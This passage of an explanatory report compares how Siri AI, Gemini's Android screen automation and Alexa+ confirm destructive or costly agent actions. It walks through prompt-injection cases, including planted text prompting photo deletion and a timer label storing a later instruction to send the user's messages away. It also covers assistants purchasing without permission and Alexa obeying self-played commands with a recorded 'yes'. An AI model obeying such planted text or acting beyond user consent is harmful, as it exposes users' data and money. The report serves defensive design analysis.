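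Neither mechanism guarantees a question before every destructive action. Developers may ignore the documentation's advice on requestConfirmation. On the automatic check, the engineer wrote that Siri "may automatically confirm" intents with side effects such as deletions, and Apple's talk describes confirmation of risky actions only as more likely. A developer who needs certainty can adopt a schema and call requestConfirmation as well. The user might then have to confirm the same deletion twice, which is a minor inconvenience when erasing a database but irritating when removing a blurred photo.

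### From a planted instruction to a question

Apple's photo example shows how the automatic check is meant to stop an attack.

1. The user makes a request, and Siri's model receives it along with text from outside, which contains a planted instruction to delete photos.
2. The model follows the instruction. It chooses Loose Leaf's deletion intent and fills in which photos to delete.
3. Before running the intent, the operating system passes the intent's risk data to a component called Risk Evaluation. The data comes from the deleteAssets schema and marks the action as destructive.
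4. Risk Evaluation combines this with the current state of the system to reach an overall level of risk.
5. If the level is high, the system asks the user. The app deletes the photos if the user agrees. If the user declines, the system never calls the app.

The attack has already succeeded against the model by the second step. The user is protected because the system asks them to confirm deleting photos when they had requested something else. If Risk Evaluation rates the action below the threshold, the system deletes the photos without asking.

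Apple singles out three kinds of side effect: deleting data, sending data out, and changing content the user shares with other people. Sending data out can do damage when the model has read planted text.

#### The timer that carries a message

Loose Leaf also has an intent that sets a timer for brewing tea. At first sight, an attacker can do little with it beyond annoying the user with a few unwanted timers, and asking for confirmation every time would spoil one of the most common uses of a voice assistant.

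But the timer schema includes an optional label, which the model writes. Suppose the user asks Siri about a web page that contains planted text. The text leads the model to set a timer whose label is itself an instruction, perhaps to send the user's messages to a certain address. The instruction remains in the label after the request ends. Later the user asks Siri to list their timers, which seems to involve no outside content. The label enters the model's context with the rest of the list, and the model may follow the attacker's instruction.

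Apple concludes that exempting timers from confirmation entirely would be unsafe. A rule based only on the type of action would either require confirmation for every timer or allow this attack. Apple therefore has Risk Evaluation consider the current state of the system. Apple has not listed what that state includes, but the example suggests that it should include content the model has recently read. A timer could then start at once after a plain spoken request, but require confirmation if the model sets it after reading a stranger's web page.

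This is the most persuasive part of Apple's case, because few app developers would think of a timer label as a way into someone's messages. An app also receives only the call itself, so the timer app couldn't detect that Siri had just read a malicious page, whereas the operating system might. The confirmation prompt would still have to show the label, since a user asked only whether to set a four-minute timer has little reason to refuse.

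### The lock-screen rule

Siri works on a locked device, so Apple gives each intent an authentication policy, which can require the user to unlock the device before the intent runs.

The developer sets the policy for a custom intent. An intent that adopts a schema starts with the policy Apple chose for that schema, based on how sensitive the action and its data are, and the developer can only make it stricter. For example, if the deleteAssets schema requires an unlocked device and Loose Leaf's developer tries to allow deletion from the lock screen, the app will not build, and the developer's tools report the minimum level allowed.

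This rule is a good example of the determinism Apple recommends. It takes effect before the app reaches any customer, and a developer can find out what it requires by trying to break it. Apple's reply in another forum thread, *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, suggests that Siri may also require unlocking based on its dynamic risk evaluation, beyond the fixed minimum.

Apple could have built confirmation the same way, with the system always asking before it carries out the most destructive schemas and deciding from context for everything else. Developers would then know that a request to erase an album always produces a confirmation prompt. The forum replies and the talk describe no such guaranteed minimum. The lock-screen rule can't substitute for it, because authentication does little against prompt injection.

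### What Apple has not published

Apple has not disclosed the level of risk at which Siri asks for confirmation, the risk data attached to each schema, or the full list of conditions that make up the system state. A developer can see that deleting photos counts as destructive but can't look up whether a particular call will require confirmation.

Stopping attackers from aiming just below the threshold is a weak reason to keep it secret, because they can buy an iPhone and experiment until they find what gets through without a prompt. Developers can experiment too, but if no prompt appears in testing, they can't tell whether one would appear in the situations that matter.

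Developers also cannot directly correct the system's estimate of an action's risk. The App Intents reference page lists properties for the authentication policy, the title, and whether system features can discover the intent, but none for declaring how risky the action is. A separate interface identifies intents that the user can undo, but Apple does not explain in its talk whether offering undo makes the system less likely to ask for confirmation.

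In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked Apple for several of the missing pieces:

- Could an intent declare a risk or sensitivity level that the system would respect?
- How should an app demand a further check of identity for a sensitive operation?
- Is there an audit trail, so that an app can show the user what Siri did and when?
- What happens when an action fails, or only partly completes, in the middle of a longer task?

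An Apple engineer replied that the session was about a different framework and suggested asking in the main forums. The existing authentication policies partly answer the question about identity, because they can require an unlocked device, but they were not designed to answer the other questions. An audit trail would distinguish Siri's actions from the user's, as Microsoft does by giving agents their own identity. Partial failure is an equally practical concern. If the tea-party agent orders tea for eight and then fails to send the invitations, the user has paid for the tea but the guests have not been invited. Asking for confirmation before each step does not undo earlier steps.

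Another developer's proposal, *Pre-Effectuation Execution Finality for Siri and App Intents*, goes further by separating permission to call an intent from permission for one specific act to take effect. Siri might have general permission to use a payment intent, but each payment would stay inactive until something outside the model had checked the amount, the recipient and whether the permission was still valid. If any check failed or gave an unclear result, the payment would not go ahead. This would deal with data poisoning more directly than a general judgement about payments does. It would also need rules about acceptable amounts and recipients, which the app or the bank is usually better placed to write than the operating system.

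Companies have somewhat more control than individual developers. At the June lab, Apple's engineers confirmed that the existing tools for managing employees' devices would apply to Siri AI, and invited companies to request more specific settings.

### What shipped in iOS 27 and macOS 27

Siri AI arrived with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, after a delay that Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, puts at two years. It can retrieve data from apps and act in them, including apps from other developers, so Apple's risk evaluation now applies to real actions. Siri AI was not available in iOS 27 in the European Union at launch, according to WinFuture's *iOS 27* (2026). AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) reported in November that wider control of Apple's own apps was still some months away.

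Apple has been more reserved about agents than its competitors. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, called consumer agents "exciting experiments" that were still "very early", according to heise online's *Apple's Passwords App Becomes Agentic*. Apple described only one product as agentic at its June keynote, a feature for changing passwords automatically, and withdrew it before the September release.

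#### Automatic password changing

Apple (2026) announced that its Passwords app would use Safari to visit websites, sign in and replace weak or compromised passwords with strong ones, "with just a tap". This feature works very differently from App Intents, because most websites do not declare an action for changing a password. A web standard lets a site publish the address of its password page, but Tsai (2026) notes in *Agentic Password Updates* that this only indicates where an agent should start. The agent still has to find its way through pages that differ from site to site, and no schema describes what a given button will do.

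In the test version, Apple's app asked for approval once, at the start, by listing the accounts it had identified as fixable and letting the user begin work on all of them with one tap. If any account used one-time sign-in codes, 9to5Mac reported, the app asked before starting for temporary access to the codes in Messages or Mail, for a period that depended on how many passwords needed changing. After that the user had nothing more to do, although they could watch the process, according to Tom's Guide's *iOS 27's new AI feature will automatically fix your weak passwords*.

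A single approval makes sense for this job, because asking at every page would defeat the purpose, but it leaves the user with little control over individual steps. Tsai thought that Apple might have kept the passwords themselves hidden from the agent, but he asked how anyone could know that it would not accidentally do something else while signed in to an account. Because the task is fixed and the user types no instructions, any action unrelated to the password is out of place, and Apple could in principle block many such actions. One reader of Tsai's blog defended the feature, arguing that it was meant for people whose poor passwords already put their accounts in danger.

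Testers' results, collected by Tsai, showed a more basic problem, which was that the agent often failed. Dan Moren, who tried the public test version in July, got new passwords for 5 of the 18 accounts the app offered to fix. Jason Snell put his success rate at about 8 per cent. These are two people's experiences, and neither reported that the agent had damaged an account.

Automatic password changes had disappeared from iOS 27 by its fifth test version. Shortly before the release, Apple updated its website to confirm that it had removed the feature from iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS 27 for the time being (Miller, 2026, *Apple says two iOS 27 features aren’t coming until a ‘future software update’*). MacRumors' *Two iOS 27 Features Won't Be Ready for Monday's Launch* (2026) attributed the delay to a need for more testing. Snell expected the feature to return before the end of 2026, but it is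 unclear whether it has.

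## The case for supervised control of the screen: Gemini on Android

Apple's system can check an action automatically only after a developer has declared it and chosen the right schema. Google also asks Android developers to declare actions, but it wants its Gemini assistant to work even in apps whose developers haven't done so. On some phones, Gemini can operate an app through its ordinary screen, as a person would, while the user watches and can stop it or take over.

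McCullough (2026), a vice-president on the Android team, made Google's case in *The Intelligent OS* in February, when the company announced a preview of the feature. Declared functions give an app more control over what an assistant does in it, but "not every interaction has a dedicated integration yet". McCullough's example is a complex pizza order for a family with particular tastes. The developer of a pizza app might declare a function for repeating the last order but not one for half-and-half toppings. The toppings are already on the screen, so an assistant that can read the screen and tap it can order them without any work by the developer.

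The other half of the argument is that users can supervise the agent. Someone who has ordered from the app before knows its screens and can spot a wrong topping or address without knowing how agents work. Google therefore lets the user watch a task live and take over at any point. As long as the user is watching, this is a reasonable safeguard against an agent's ordinary mistakes.

### How an app declares a function

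An AppFunction is an action that an Android app declares so that an authorized assistant can call it. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* gives the example of a user who wants a reminder to pick up a package at work at 5 pm. The developer of a to-do app has marked the function createTask in the app's code and described its inputs (a title, a time and a place) in comments beside it. Google's software library uses these to generate a file listing the app's functions, which Android indexes on the phone. Gemini searches the index, picks createTask and fills in the inputs, and the app's own code creates the task.

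A caller needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission to find or run another app's functions. Android grants it "only to authorized system assistants", so an ordinary app cannot get it by asking the user.

The permission is only one of several checks. *Android intelligent OS core modules* (utzcoz, 2026) traces them through Android's published source code. When an assistant calls a function, a system service confirms that the caller is the app it claims to be and that no employer policy forbids the call. It then checks the caller's permission, its access to the target app, and whether the function is switched on. If any check fails, the target app's code never runs, regardless of the model's output.

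These checks cover which assistant is calling and which app it is calling, but not what the function will do. Android records access for each pair of assistant and app, so if a notes app declares one function that lists notes and another that deletes them, an assistant with access to the app can call either. Google's overview doesn't describe an equivalent to the risk data that Apple attaches to its schemas, so Gemini or the app is responsible for asking the user before a deletion.

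The user has some control over access. According to Google's *AppFunctionManager*, a reference page for developers, version 37.2 of Android's programming interface lets an app support the user's control over calls to its functions. If the developer has not adopted this, Android gives the assistant "always allow" access unless the user restricts it in the settings. Google plans to end that exception in a future release.

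Progress on AppFunctions so far supports McCullough's view that declarations will not cover most apps soon. In February, Gemini could find photos in Samsung's Gallery app on the Galaxy S26 and handle calendars, notes and to-do lists on phones from several makers. In May, the connection to Gemini was still a private preview for trusted testers, according to an earlier version of Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*. Google announced a wider preview on 28 October, at first for developers in the United States, as Rao (2026) reported in *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search*. A developer now has to apply, register the app with Google and submit it. Only testers chosen by the developer can use the app's connection to Gemini until that connection is published.

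### How Gemini operates the screen

Android's framework for screen automation is called Computer Control. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, only an assistant preinstalled by the phone's maker can use it, and that assistant also needs a privileged permission. The assistant requests a session for up to six named apps. Android asks the user for permission, then runs the apps on a virtual display in the background, much as if the user were casting them to a television. Gemini takes a screenshot, decides what to do, sends the app a tap, a swipe or some text, and takes another screenshot.

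Gemini operates the apps the user has already installed, with their existing data. If the user has signed in to a ride app and saved a home address and a card there, Gemini can use them. Android's sandbox still stops Gemini from reading the ride app's files, but Gemini does not need them when it can operate the app as the signed-in user. The term "virtual phone environment", used in Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, suggests more separation than there is. Google's virtual display separates only the screen, whereas Microsoft's agent workspace gave the agent its own account as well as its own desktop.

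The user can tap "View progress" in the chat or a notification to watch the virtual display live. "Take control" lets the user operate the app by hand. utzcoz found in the source code that Android can pass touches from the live view to the virtual display, or move the app to the phone's main screen. The user can also stop the task from the notification.

Google explained its safeguards in a security post, *Android's Agentic Future*. David Kleidermacher, Google's vice-president for platform security and privacy, published the post on 12 May 2026, according to *Google Details Security and Privacy Framework for Gemini Intelligence on Android* (Webster, 2026). Kleidermacher wrote that if the user leaves the live view while Gemini is working, a small notification stays at the top of the screen, and the user cannot dismiss it.

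### A ride to the airport

Google's help page, in a version from June 2026, sets out how a task such as booking a ride should go.

1. The user opens the Gemini app and types or speaks the request: "Book a ride to the airport".
2. Gemini checks whether it can use a connected app, which is an app or service with its own link to Gemini. If it can, it uses the link instead of the screen.
3. Otherwise Gemini may ask for more details before it draws up a plan. The user may have to confirm the plan, and can change it by typing a correction. The first time, the user must also give the Google app permission to use screen automation.
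4. Gemini opens the ride app on the virtual display and works in the background, even if the user closes the chat.
5. If the ride app requires a password, Gemini may pause and ask the user to take control. If Gemini is about to change an address or send the driver a message, it "aims to ask" for confirmation first.
6. When the ride is ready to book, the user completes the final step by confirming the booking.

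If a user abandons a grocery order at the last step, the items may stay in the cart, and the user could accidentally buy them with the next order.

### Who makes the last tap

Google has described the final step in different ways. McCullough wrote that Gemini was "designed to alert users" before it completed a sensitive task such as a purchase. Kleidermacher wrote that it was "designed to require user confirmation before making purchases on your behalf", which implies that Gemini completes the purchase after the user agrees. On the help page, Google instead tells users to complete the final step themselves, and lists finalizing a transaction among the actions for which Gemini may hand over control.

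The help page is the most specific of the three, and a test in November is consistent with it. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, describes asking Gemini to order a meal through Zomato, an Indian delivery app. Gemini found the restaurant and the dish, chose the right portion size and added the meal to the cart, along with a free dessert. It then stopped and asked Siddiqui to finish the payment. In normal use, then, the user completes a purchase, while Gemini sends a message or changes an address itself once the user approves.

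But this isn't guaranteed. Google warns on the same help page that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, either by mistake or because it followed planted instructions. It can do this because Computer Control lets it tap anywhere in an app it is operating. Google writes on the developer page that the assistant "can" hand over to the user for a transaction, but does not describe any check by Android that would force it to. The position of a tap does not identify it as a payment, so in an app with a saved card and a single order button, the user gets to make the last tap only if Gemini recognizes that button in time.

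### What Android enforces and what Gemini is designed to do

Android imposes some of the limits on screen automation, and these would hold even if planted text misled the model. Other limits are part of Gemini.

| Limit | Applied by |
|---|---|
| Only a preinstalled assistant with a privileged permission can operate other apps | Android |
| The assistant needs the user's permission to operate apps | Android |
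| A session covers at most six apps, and only one session runs at a time | Android |
| No session starts while the phone is locked | Android |
| The user takes over for passwords, signing in and payment | Gemini |
| The user confirms messages and changes of address | Gemini |
| Gemini refuses harmful or prohibited tasks | Gemini |
| Gemini takes only actions relevant to the task | Gemini |

Google writes that Gemini's safeguards "don't guarantee protection against all risks". It does not specify on the help page which safeguards are deterministic and which rely on the model's judgement.

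It is harder to tell what keeps Gemini inside the chosen apps. Kleidermacher's post says Gemini can access only the apps the user allows "and not the rest of your device". The help page says only that Google designed Gemini to restrict itself to relevant apps. In the March source code, utzcoz found two modes. In strict mode, Android blocks every app that is not on the session's list, while the older mode blocks only the app that manages permissions. It is unclear which mode phones use now, and the framework has changed since then. The March code allowed five sessions at once, while Google's developer page gives a limit of one. In strict mode, if Gemini were deceived while booking a ride, it could not open the user's email, but it could still do anything the ride app allowed.

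The permission covers screen automation as a whole, and users can choose "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow". In a test version of Android 16, "Ask every time" was the default, according to 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’*. Kleidermacher promised a switch for each app later in 2026, as well as a history of which assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used. At the end of August, Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision*, reported that a test version of Android had a new settings page for agents, but it was still empty. The activity history and a planned indicator for agents working in the background had not arrived.

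Kleidermacher wrote that Google was "building new safeguards into Android" against prompt injection, similar to those in its Chrome browser, but did not explain how they work. The post gave more detail on privacy technologies that protect data while AI features process it, such as Private AI Compute for work done on Google's servers. Privacy Guides' *Android Introduces New Privacy and Security Protections* (2026) objected that it was unclear which features these technologies covered. Kleidermacher linked them to features that act without a request, such as Magic Cue, which offers suggestions.

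### Supervising a task that runs in the background

Google's help page tells users that monitoring a task is "the most important way to protect against risk" and that they are responsible for Gemini's mistakes, including unexpected purchases. 9to5Google's *Gemini ‘screen automation’ will place orders, book rides for you on Android* reported a shorter warning in a test release of the Google app, which said users were responsible for what Gemini did and should "supervise it closely".

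Google advises against using screen automation for emergencies or tasks involving sensitive information. It also advises users to take control and enter passwords and payment details in the app itself, rather than type them into the chat. The text that 9to5Google found warned that trained reviewers look at screenshots of Gemini's work in apps if the Keep Activity setting is on. These screenshots can show private information that the user never typed into the chat, such as a home address in a ride app.

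This advice conflicts with the feature's main attraction, which is that Gemini works in the background while the user does something else. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) tried it for groceries, food orders and rides, and found it futuristic but imperfect. Singh opens by asking whether readers want to spend time watching Gemini use their phone. Users save little effort if they watch every tap, but if they look only at the end, they depend on what the last screen shows. A checkout page normally lists the items, the price and the address, so a careful look should catch a wrong item, but it would probably not reveal a message Gemini had sent to the driver along the way.

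### Which apps, phones and countries

Screen automation could in principle work in almost any app, but Google allows it in relatively few. It began in March 2026 with six: Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks. In July Google announced support for more than 40. Siddiqui found that by 12 November the list Google sends to phones had grown to 114, with 20 more in a test version of Android. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, so a counterfeit Uber app would not qualify. Zomato was on the list, but Gemini could not operate its Indian rival Swiggy, which was not listed.

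The list weakens the claim that screen control gives an assistant immediate access to everyone's apps. A person in India who orders from Swiggy has to wait for Google to add the app, much as an iPhone owner has to wait for a developer to adopt a schema. But the list is also a useful safeguard, since Google can keep Gemini out of apps it considers too dangerous. By November the list also included Microsoft Outlook and the workplace chat service Slack, though Gemini could not yet work directly in Outlook. An email app would expose an agent that operates the screen to the full lethal trifecta that Apple warns about.

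Availability also depends on the phone and the country. The first preview covered the Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones in the United States and South Korea. Google released Android 17 on 16 June, as the Japanese site ケータイ Watch reported in *「Android 17」正式版の特徴とは* (2026), but installing it did not by itself add screen automation to a phone. Task automation became part of Gemini Intelligence, a set of features for expensive recent phones that reached the Pixel 11 and Samsung's newest folding phones over the summer. On 10 November, Thirumalai (2026) announced in *Gemini Intelligence* that the set was coming to the Pixel 10 line and Motorola's Signature 27.

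Task automation reached the United Kingdom, India and Japan the same day, according to *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026). It remained a beta feature for people aged 18 or over. In June Google also required users to sign in with a personal account, not a work or school one.

### Declared functions compared with screen control

Google treats screen control as the second choice, since Gemini uses a connected app when there is one. Anthropic's Claude follows a similar order on computers. Declared functions are usually faster and less prone to error, because an agent that calls a function such as createTask doesn't have to find a button. Android Authority's *Here's how Google is quietly reimagining how you use your Android phone* says that agents that navigate by sight have to find each button by trial and error, and that its writer often took back control because the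 agent was spending too long on something simple.

Declared functions also let the developer decide what an assistant can do. In *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, Google tells developers that they are "fully in control" with AppFunctions, whereas with Computer Control the preinstalled assistant is in control. A shop could declare a function that adds items to a cart but not one that pays. Gemini could then fill the cart but could not place the order through a declared function, even if an attacker deceived it. When Gemini controls the screen, the pay button is available to it as it is to any user.

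Screen control is easier to supervise than a declared function. The user can see Gemini choose the wrong contact on screen and step in, but a declared function runs out of sight and may finish before anyone could react. Android Authority raised this worry about AppFunctions, asking what would happen if Gemini picked the wrong contact or made an incorrect purchase with no manual check along the way. Android keeps a record for seven days, which could help afterwards, but the entries utzcoz describes identify the assistant, the app and the time, not the function. They would show that Gemini had used a notes app at noon, but not whether it had added or deleted a note.

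Neither method keeps planted text away from the model. In one of Google's examples for AppFunctions, a user asks Gemini to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. Gemini calls the email app's search function and reads the results, which could include an attacker's instructions as well as the recipe. When Gemini works through the screen, it may also read unrelated reviews, advertisements and chat messages. The system could at least check a call to a declared function before running it, as Apple's does. Android's published checks do not depend on what the function does, so Google has yet to use this safety advantage of AppFunctions.

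The two methods may also conflict. According to the June help page, screen automation does not work in apps that are available as connected apps, and publishing AppFunctions for Gemini makes an app a connected app. If Google applies this rule strictly, a pizza company that publishes only a function for repeating the last order would gain control over what Gemini can do in its app, but its customers could no longer ask Gemini for half-and-half toppings.

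## The case for confirming in conversation: Alexa+

Google's supervision depends on a screen the user can watch, but many of Amazon's Echo speakers have no screen. Alexa+, the version of Amazon's voice assistant that uses language models, relies on conversation instead. Before it books a table or cancels an appointment, it is supposed to repeat the details and wait for the user to agree.

Users interact with a speaker by voice, so a check has to be spoken for them to notice it. They also need to hear the details, because a booking can include some that they did not mention in the request. According to Amazon's *Alexa+ MCP Client and App Lifecycle*, Alexa+ searches earlier conversations for times, user information and other context before it calls a partner's service, and asks the user only for what is still missing.

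Conversation lets people correct a mistake as well as reject it. In an example from Amazon's *Functional Requirements*, a customer asks for a table for four on Friday at seven and then says, "Actually, make it Saturday". Only the date should change. Someone with wet hands in a kitchen can say this more easily than reopen a form on a phone.

### How Alexa+ reaches a service

Amazon's device chief, Panos Panay, told Fortune (2025) that more than 150 partners were helping to connect Alexa+ to services such as OpenTable and Uber. Each partner connects its service through an add-on. The user can link an existing account by signing in to the partner's service, usually on a phone, and allowing Alexa+ to use the account. Alexa+ can then make bookings there without knowing the password.

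Amazon's *Overview of the Category SDK* lists six kinds of service with ready-made conversations: food ordering, home services, local appointments, restaurant reservations, rides and tickets. For most of these, Amazon defines a set of functions and the partner writes the code behind them. Ride services connect through the Model Context Protocol instead. In both cases, Alexa+ conducts the conversation and the partner carries out the request.

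Alexa+ can also work through websites. When Tuohy asked for an electrician in *I tasked Alexa Plus with tackling my to-do list*, a summer 2025 test for The Verge, Alexa+ reported that it was sending the request through the website of Thumbtack, a marketplace for tradespeople. Amazon's published home-services interface for partners supports such "WebAction" connections, with progress updates such as "almost done". A speaker can offer only spoken updates, whereas a Gemini user can open a live view of the app.

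### Why containing the speaker does little

When someone speaks to Alexa, the device sends a recording to Amazon's cloud, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Amazon's servers interpret the recording and call the partner's servers, which make the booking. The partner also takes any payment. Amazon's *Payments for Alexa+* tells partners that Amazon "does not initiate the charge".

The speaker picks up the user's speech and plays the reply. Even if its operating system perfectly confined every program on the device, Alexa+ could still buy the wrong concert ticket, because the purchase does not involve any file or app on the speaker. Microsoft's containers, by contrast, protect a Windows user because the files at risk are on the computer.

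The nearest equivalent in Alexa+ is a set of permissions in the cloud. For example, Amazon's *Ticketing SPI* says that before Alexa+ completes a ticket purchase, it checks that the user has allowed it to share their name, email address and phone number and to use automatic payment. These permissions limit the kinds of thing an add-on can do, but permission to buy tickets covers an expensive seat on the wrong night as well as the seat the user wanted, and only the spoken question lets the user reject the wrong one before Alexa+ buys it.

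For the six ready-made categories, that question comes from the agent's own program, running on Amazon's servers. The partner receives a request marked as confirmed and cannot independently check what the user heard or answered.

### Booking a home service

Amazon's *How to Request Home Services with Alexa+* describes one point at which the user confirms. When the user asks for a house cleaner, for example, Alexa lists providers. If the user has not linked an account with the service, Alexa guides them through linking one first. Alexa sends the request only after the user confirms or edits it.

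What happens after the user says yes depends on the partner. With most home-service partners, Alexa+ messages the chosen professional a description of the job and the user's contact details, and the professional gets in touch to arrange a visit. Other partners choose the professional themselves and take bookings in two stages. Alexa+ first requests an estimate and presents the charges, taxes and cancellation policy. Once the user picks a payment method and confirms, Alexa+ sends the partner a second request to make the booking. The two-stage process is the better safeguard because the user hears a price before committing to anything.

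Tuohy's attempt to book an electrician shows how messaging can mislead. She asked Alexa+ to schedule a visit for a week later and answered several questions about her house and the fault. A few hours later, the electrician texted, asking her to call or text to arrange an appointment. She also received an email from Thumbtack, "the first of many". Alexa+ had only sent an enquiry, which is how the messaging interface works. The question Alexa+ asks before sending one should therefore make clear that the user is sharing contact details and not yet booking an appointment.

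Alexa+ can't undo a home-service request either. Amazon tells users to contact the provider to change or cancel one. According to Amazon's *How to Book Local Services with Alexa+*, users can ask Alexa to cancel haircuts and other local appointments, but if there is a fee, Alexa must announce it and get their agreement first.

### Buying a ticket

According to Amazon's *About Ticketing with Alexa+*, a user buying tickets first grants permission to share information with the seller. Alexa then asks about the date, venue and seats, which the user can review on a screen if the device has one. Once the user confirms these details and the purchase goes through, Alexa announces it and adds the event to the user's Alexa calendar. The seller emails the ticket details and handles disputes and refunds.

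In the ticketing interface, the seller holds the chosen seats temporarily in a cart, and a separate call takes the payment. If Alexa+ repeats that call for the same cart, the seller must return the original order and not charge the customer again.

Tuohy tried this with balcony seats for a Chris Isaak concert at $98.15 each. Alexa+ took her through each step on the screen of an Echo Show 15, ending at a checkout button with her card details already filled in. She cancelled, and Alexa confirmed that it had released the tickets. Later that day she got a notice in the Alexa app that anyone with access to her Alexa devices could order tickets, and she wanted the option to require a PIN.

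For shopping, Amazon's *Policy Requirements*, dated July 2026, require a spoken confirmation, a four-digit voice code and a written confirmation for purchases over $100. The rules for bookings set no such threshold. Alexa+ handles the code, the choice of card and the final confirmation at checkout, so developers do not have to build the code prompt. Alexa+ makes some purchases without asking at the time. PPC Land reported that a user can set a target price for a product, and Alexa+ buys it with the default card and address when the price falls that far, even overnight. The user has agreed to the price in advance, but by then may have forgotten the request or bought the product elsewhere.

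### Messages, calls and devices in the home

Alexa+ asks the user to review and confirm a dictated email before sending it, according to Amazon's *Using Email to Contacts with Alexa+*. If the user has not linked an email account, Alexa sends the draft to the user's own inbox, so any mistake stays private. With a linked account, Alexa can email only that user's contacts, not those of other people in the household.

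Alexa appears to place calls without asking for confirmation. Amazon's *Make Alexa Calls with Your Voice* gives phrases such as "Call Mom" and describes no confirming question. A misheard name could therefore ring the wrong person, though the caller would normally hear the mistake and hang up. Amazon blocks premium-rate numbers and most international ones, which prevents the most expensive errors even if nobody is paying attention.

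For devices in the home, the check depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Lights and thermostats ordinarily respond at once. Alexa could lock many smart locks before it could unlock any, and when Amazon added unlocking, it was off by default. To enable it, users had to re-enter their Amazon email address and password and set a PIN, which they then had to speak each time, according to Consumer Reports. Meross, which makes garage-door openers, also disables opening by voice by default and requires a four-digit PIN, according to its *Why can't I use the Alexa app to unlock the garage door*. For cars, Amazon tells developers in *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* to require a PIN or a one-time password before unlocking or disarming.

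A PIN is a stronger check than a spoken "yes" because a stray word can't satisfy it and a visitor doesn't know it. But when a user says the PIN aloud, anyone in the room may overhear it. The lock maker Schlage (2023) advises changing it regularly. Schlage also allows unlocking as part of an Alexa routine, a set of actions that the user arranges in advance, so a user can decide to unlock a door well before it unlocks.

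### From developers' choice to Amazon's rules

Developers had more discretion under the older Alexa Skills Kit, Amazon's tools for building voice apps called skills. A skill could confirm a single detail, such as a destination, or the whole request. In Amazon's example of a flight booking, confirming the destination, departure date and return date separately doubles the number of questions for the customer. Amazon recommended confirming single details sparingly, where errors were likely or important, and confirming the whole request at the end. It advised confirming actions where a mistake would be inconvenient, such as sending a text message or booking a flight.

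This was advice, and the developer also had to write the code that handled the answer. Alexa marked the conversation as complete whether the customer said yes or no, so a skill that checked only for completion could book the flight after a refusal. Amazon's own sample code for this step uses a variable before defining it, so a skill that copied the code exactly would crash without booking the flight when the customer said no.

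Amazon has turned much of this advice into requirements for Alexa+. An add-on must get explicit confirmation, with key details, before "any high-consequence action", such as payment, cancellation or deletion. Customers must hear or see the full price, including taxes and fees, before they agree to buy. On a device without a screen, the add-on must read back all key details and get an explicit yes. Booking services must also confirm afterwards in writing, by email, text message or a card in the Alexa app.

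Amazon enforces these rules by reviewing add-ons before release. In the six ready-made categories, Amazon's own software runs the conversation, so a careless developer has less opportunity to leave out the confirmation question. Developers who connect their own service through the more flexible MCP Toolkit control the experience up to payment. A free restaurant booking never reaches Amazon's checkout, so if a developer fails to ask for confirmation before cancelling one, the review may be the only chance to catch the mistake.

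The wording of the read-back is also less predictable than the rule behind it. According to Amazon's *Design Guide*, developers influence what Alexa says through the data they return, which Alexa works into its reply. A developer can therefore supply the correct date and price without controlling the sentence the customer hears.

### Weaknesses peculiar to voice

Speech is slow, and the listener cannot look back at it. Amazon advises keeping spoken replies under 30 seconds, which leaves little time for an itinerary, a price breakdown and a cancellation policy. Amazon also rejects add-ons that recite private personal information aloud. This stops other people from overhearing the information, but it could also leave a home address, often the detail most worth checking, out of the spoken confirmation.

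A voice assistant can hear a yes when the user has not agreed, or is not even talking to it. In 2018 an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. Amazon said the device had misheard background talk as its wake word, then as a request to send a message, then as the contact's name. Alexa asked aloud whether the name was right, but the couple didn't notice, and it mistook more of their conversation for a yes.

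Sound from a television could cause the same sequence, and so can sound from the speaker itself. In *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022), Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella made Echo devices obey commands played through the devices' own loudspeakers. When a command needed confirmation, they added a recorded "yes" a few seconds later. Both cases predate Alexa+, and neither shows how often such failures happen now. But Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode when someone joins Alexa+. In this mode, a device keeps listening briefly after it replies, so the user doesn't have to repeat the wake word. This makes conversation easier, but it also creates another opportunity for the device to mistake background speech for an answer.

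Voice profiles help Alexa identify who is speaking. Alexa can learn a person's voice and estimate the likelihood of a match, and Amazon requires a voice profile for the Alexa PIN and one-time password that protect cars. Checking for a match makes it harder for a guest or a television presenter to approve an action. It doesn't help when Alexa gets a detail of the request wrong, because the authorized user may still approve the mistaken action.

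Screens help with misunderstood details. Amazon requires the spoken and displayed information to match, and wants the price, name and date visible without scrolling. Yet Tuohy had a screen when she asked Alexa+ for a dinner reservation and moved it to a Friday two weeks away. Alexa+ offered her "Friday, July 31st" at 7 pm and she agreed. In 2025 that date was a Thursday, and OpenTable sent a text message confirming the table for Thursday. Because the day and date contradicted each other, her agreement left it unclear whether she wanted the Friday or the 31st.

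The text message exposed the error in time for Alexa+ to move the booking to Friday 1 August at her request. Written confirmation works well for a restaurant booking, which is easy to change, but less well for a nonrefundable concert ticket. Ordinary software could also have compared the weekday with the date before Alexa+ asked the question.

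## The case for leaving the decision to the app that carries out the action

Some people argue that the app or service carrying out an action should decide whether to allow it, whatever limits the operating system sets, because it has records that the agent lacks. When Alexa+ got the date of a restaurant booking wrong, a text message from OpenTable revealed the mistake. OpenTable had the actual booking to refer to, rather than just the assistant's version of the conversation. Banks, shops and messaging services have the same advantage over an agent.

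### What a bank can check

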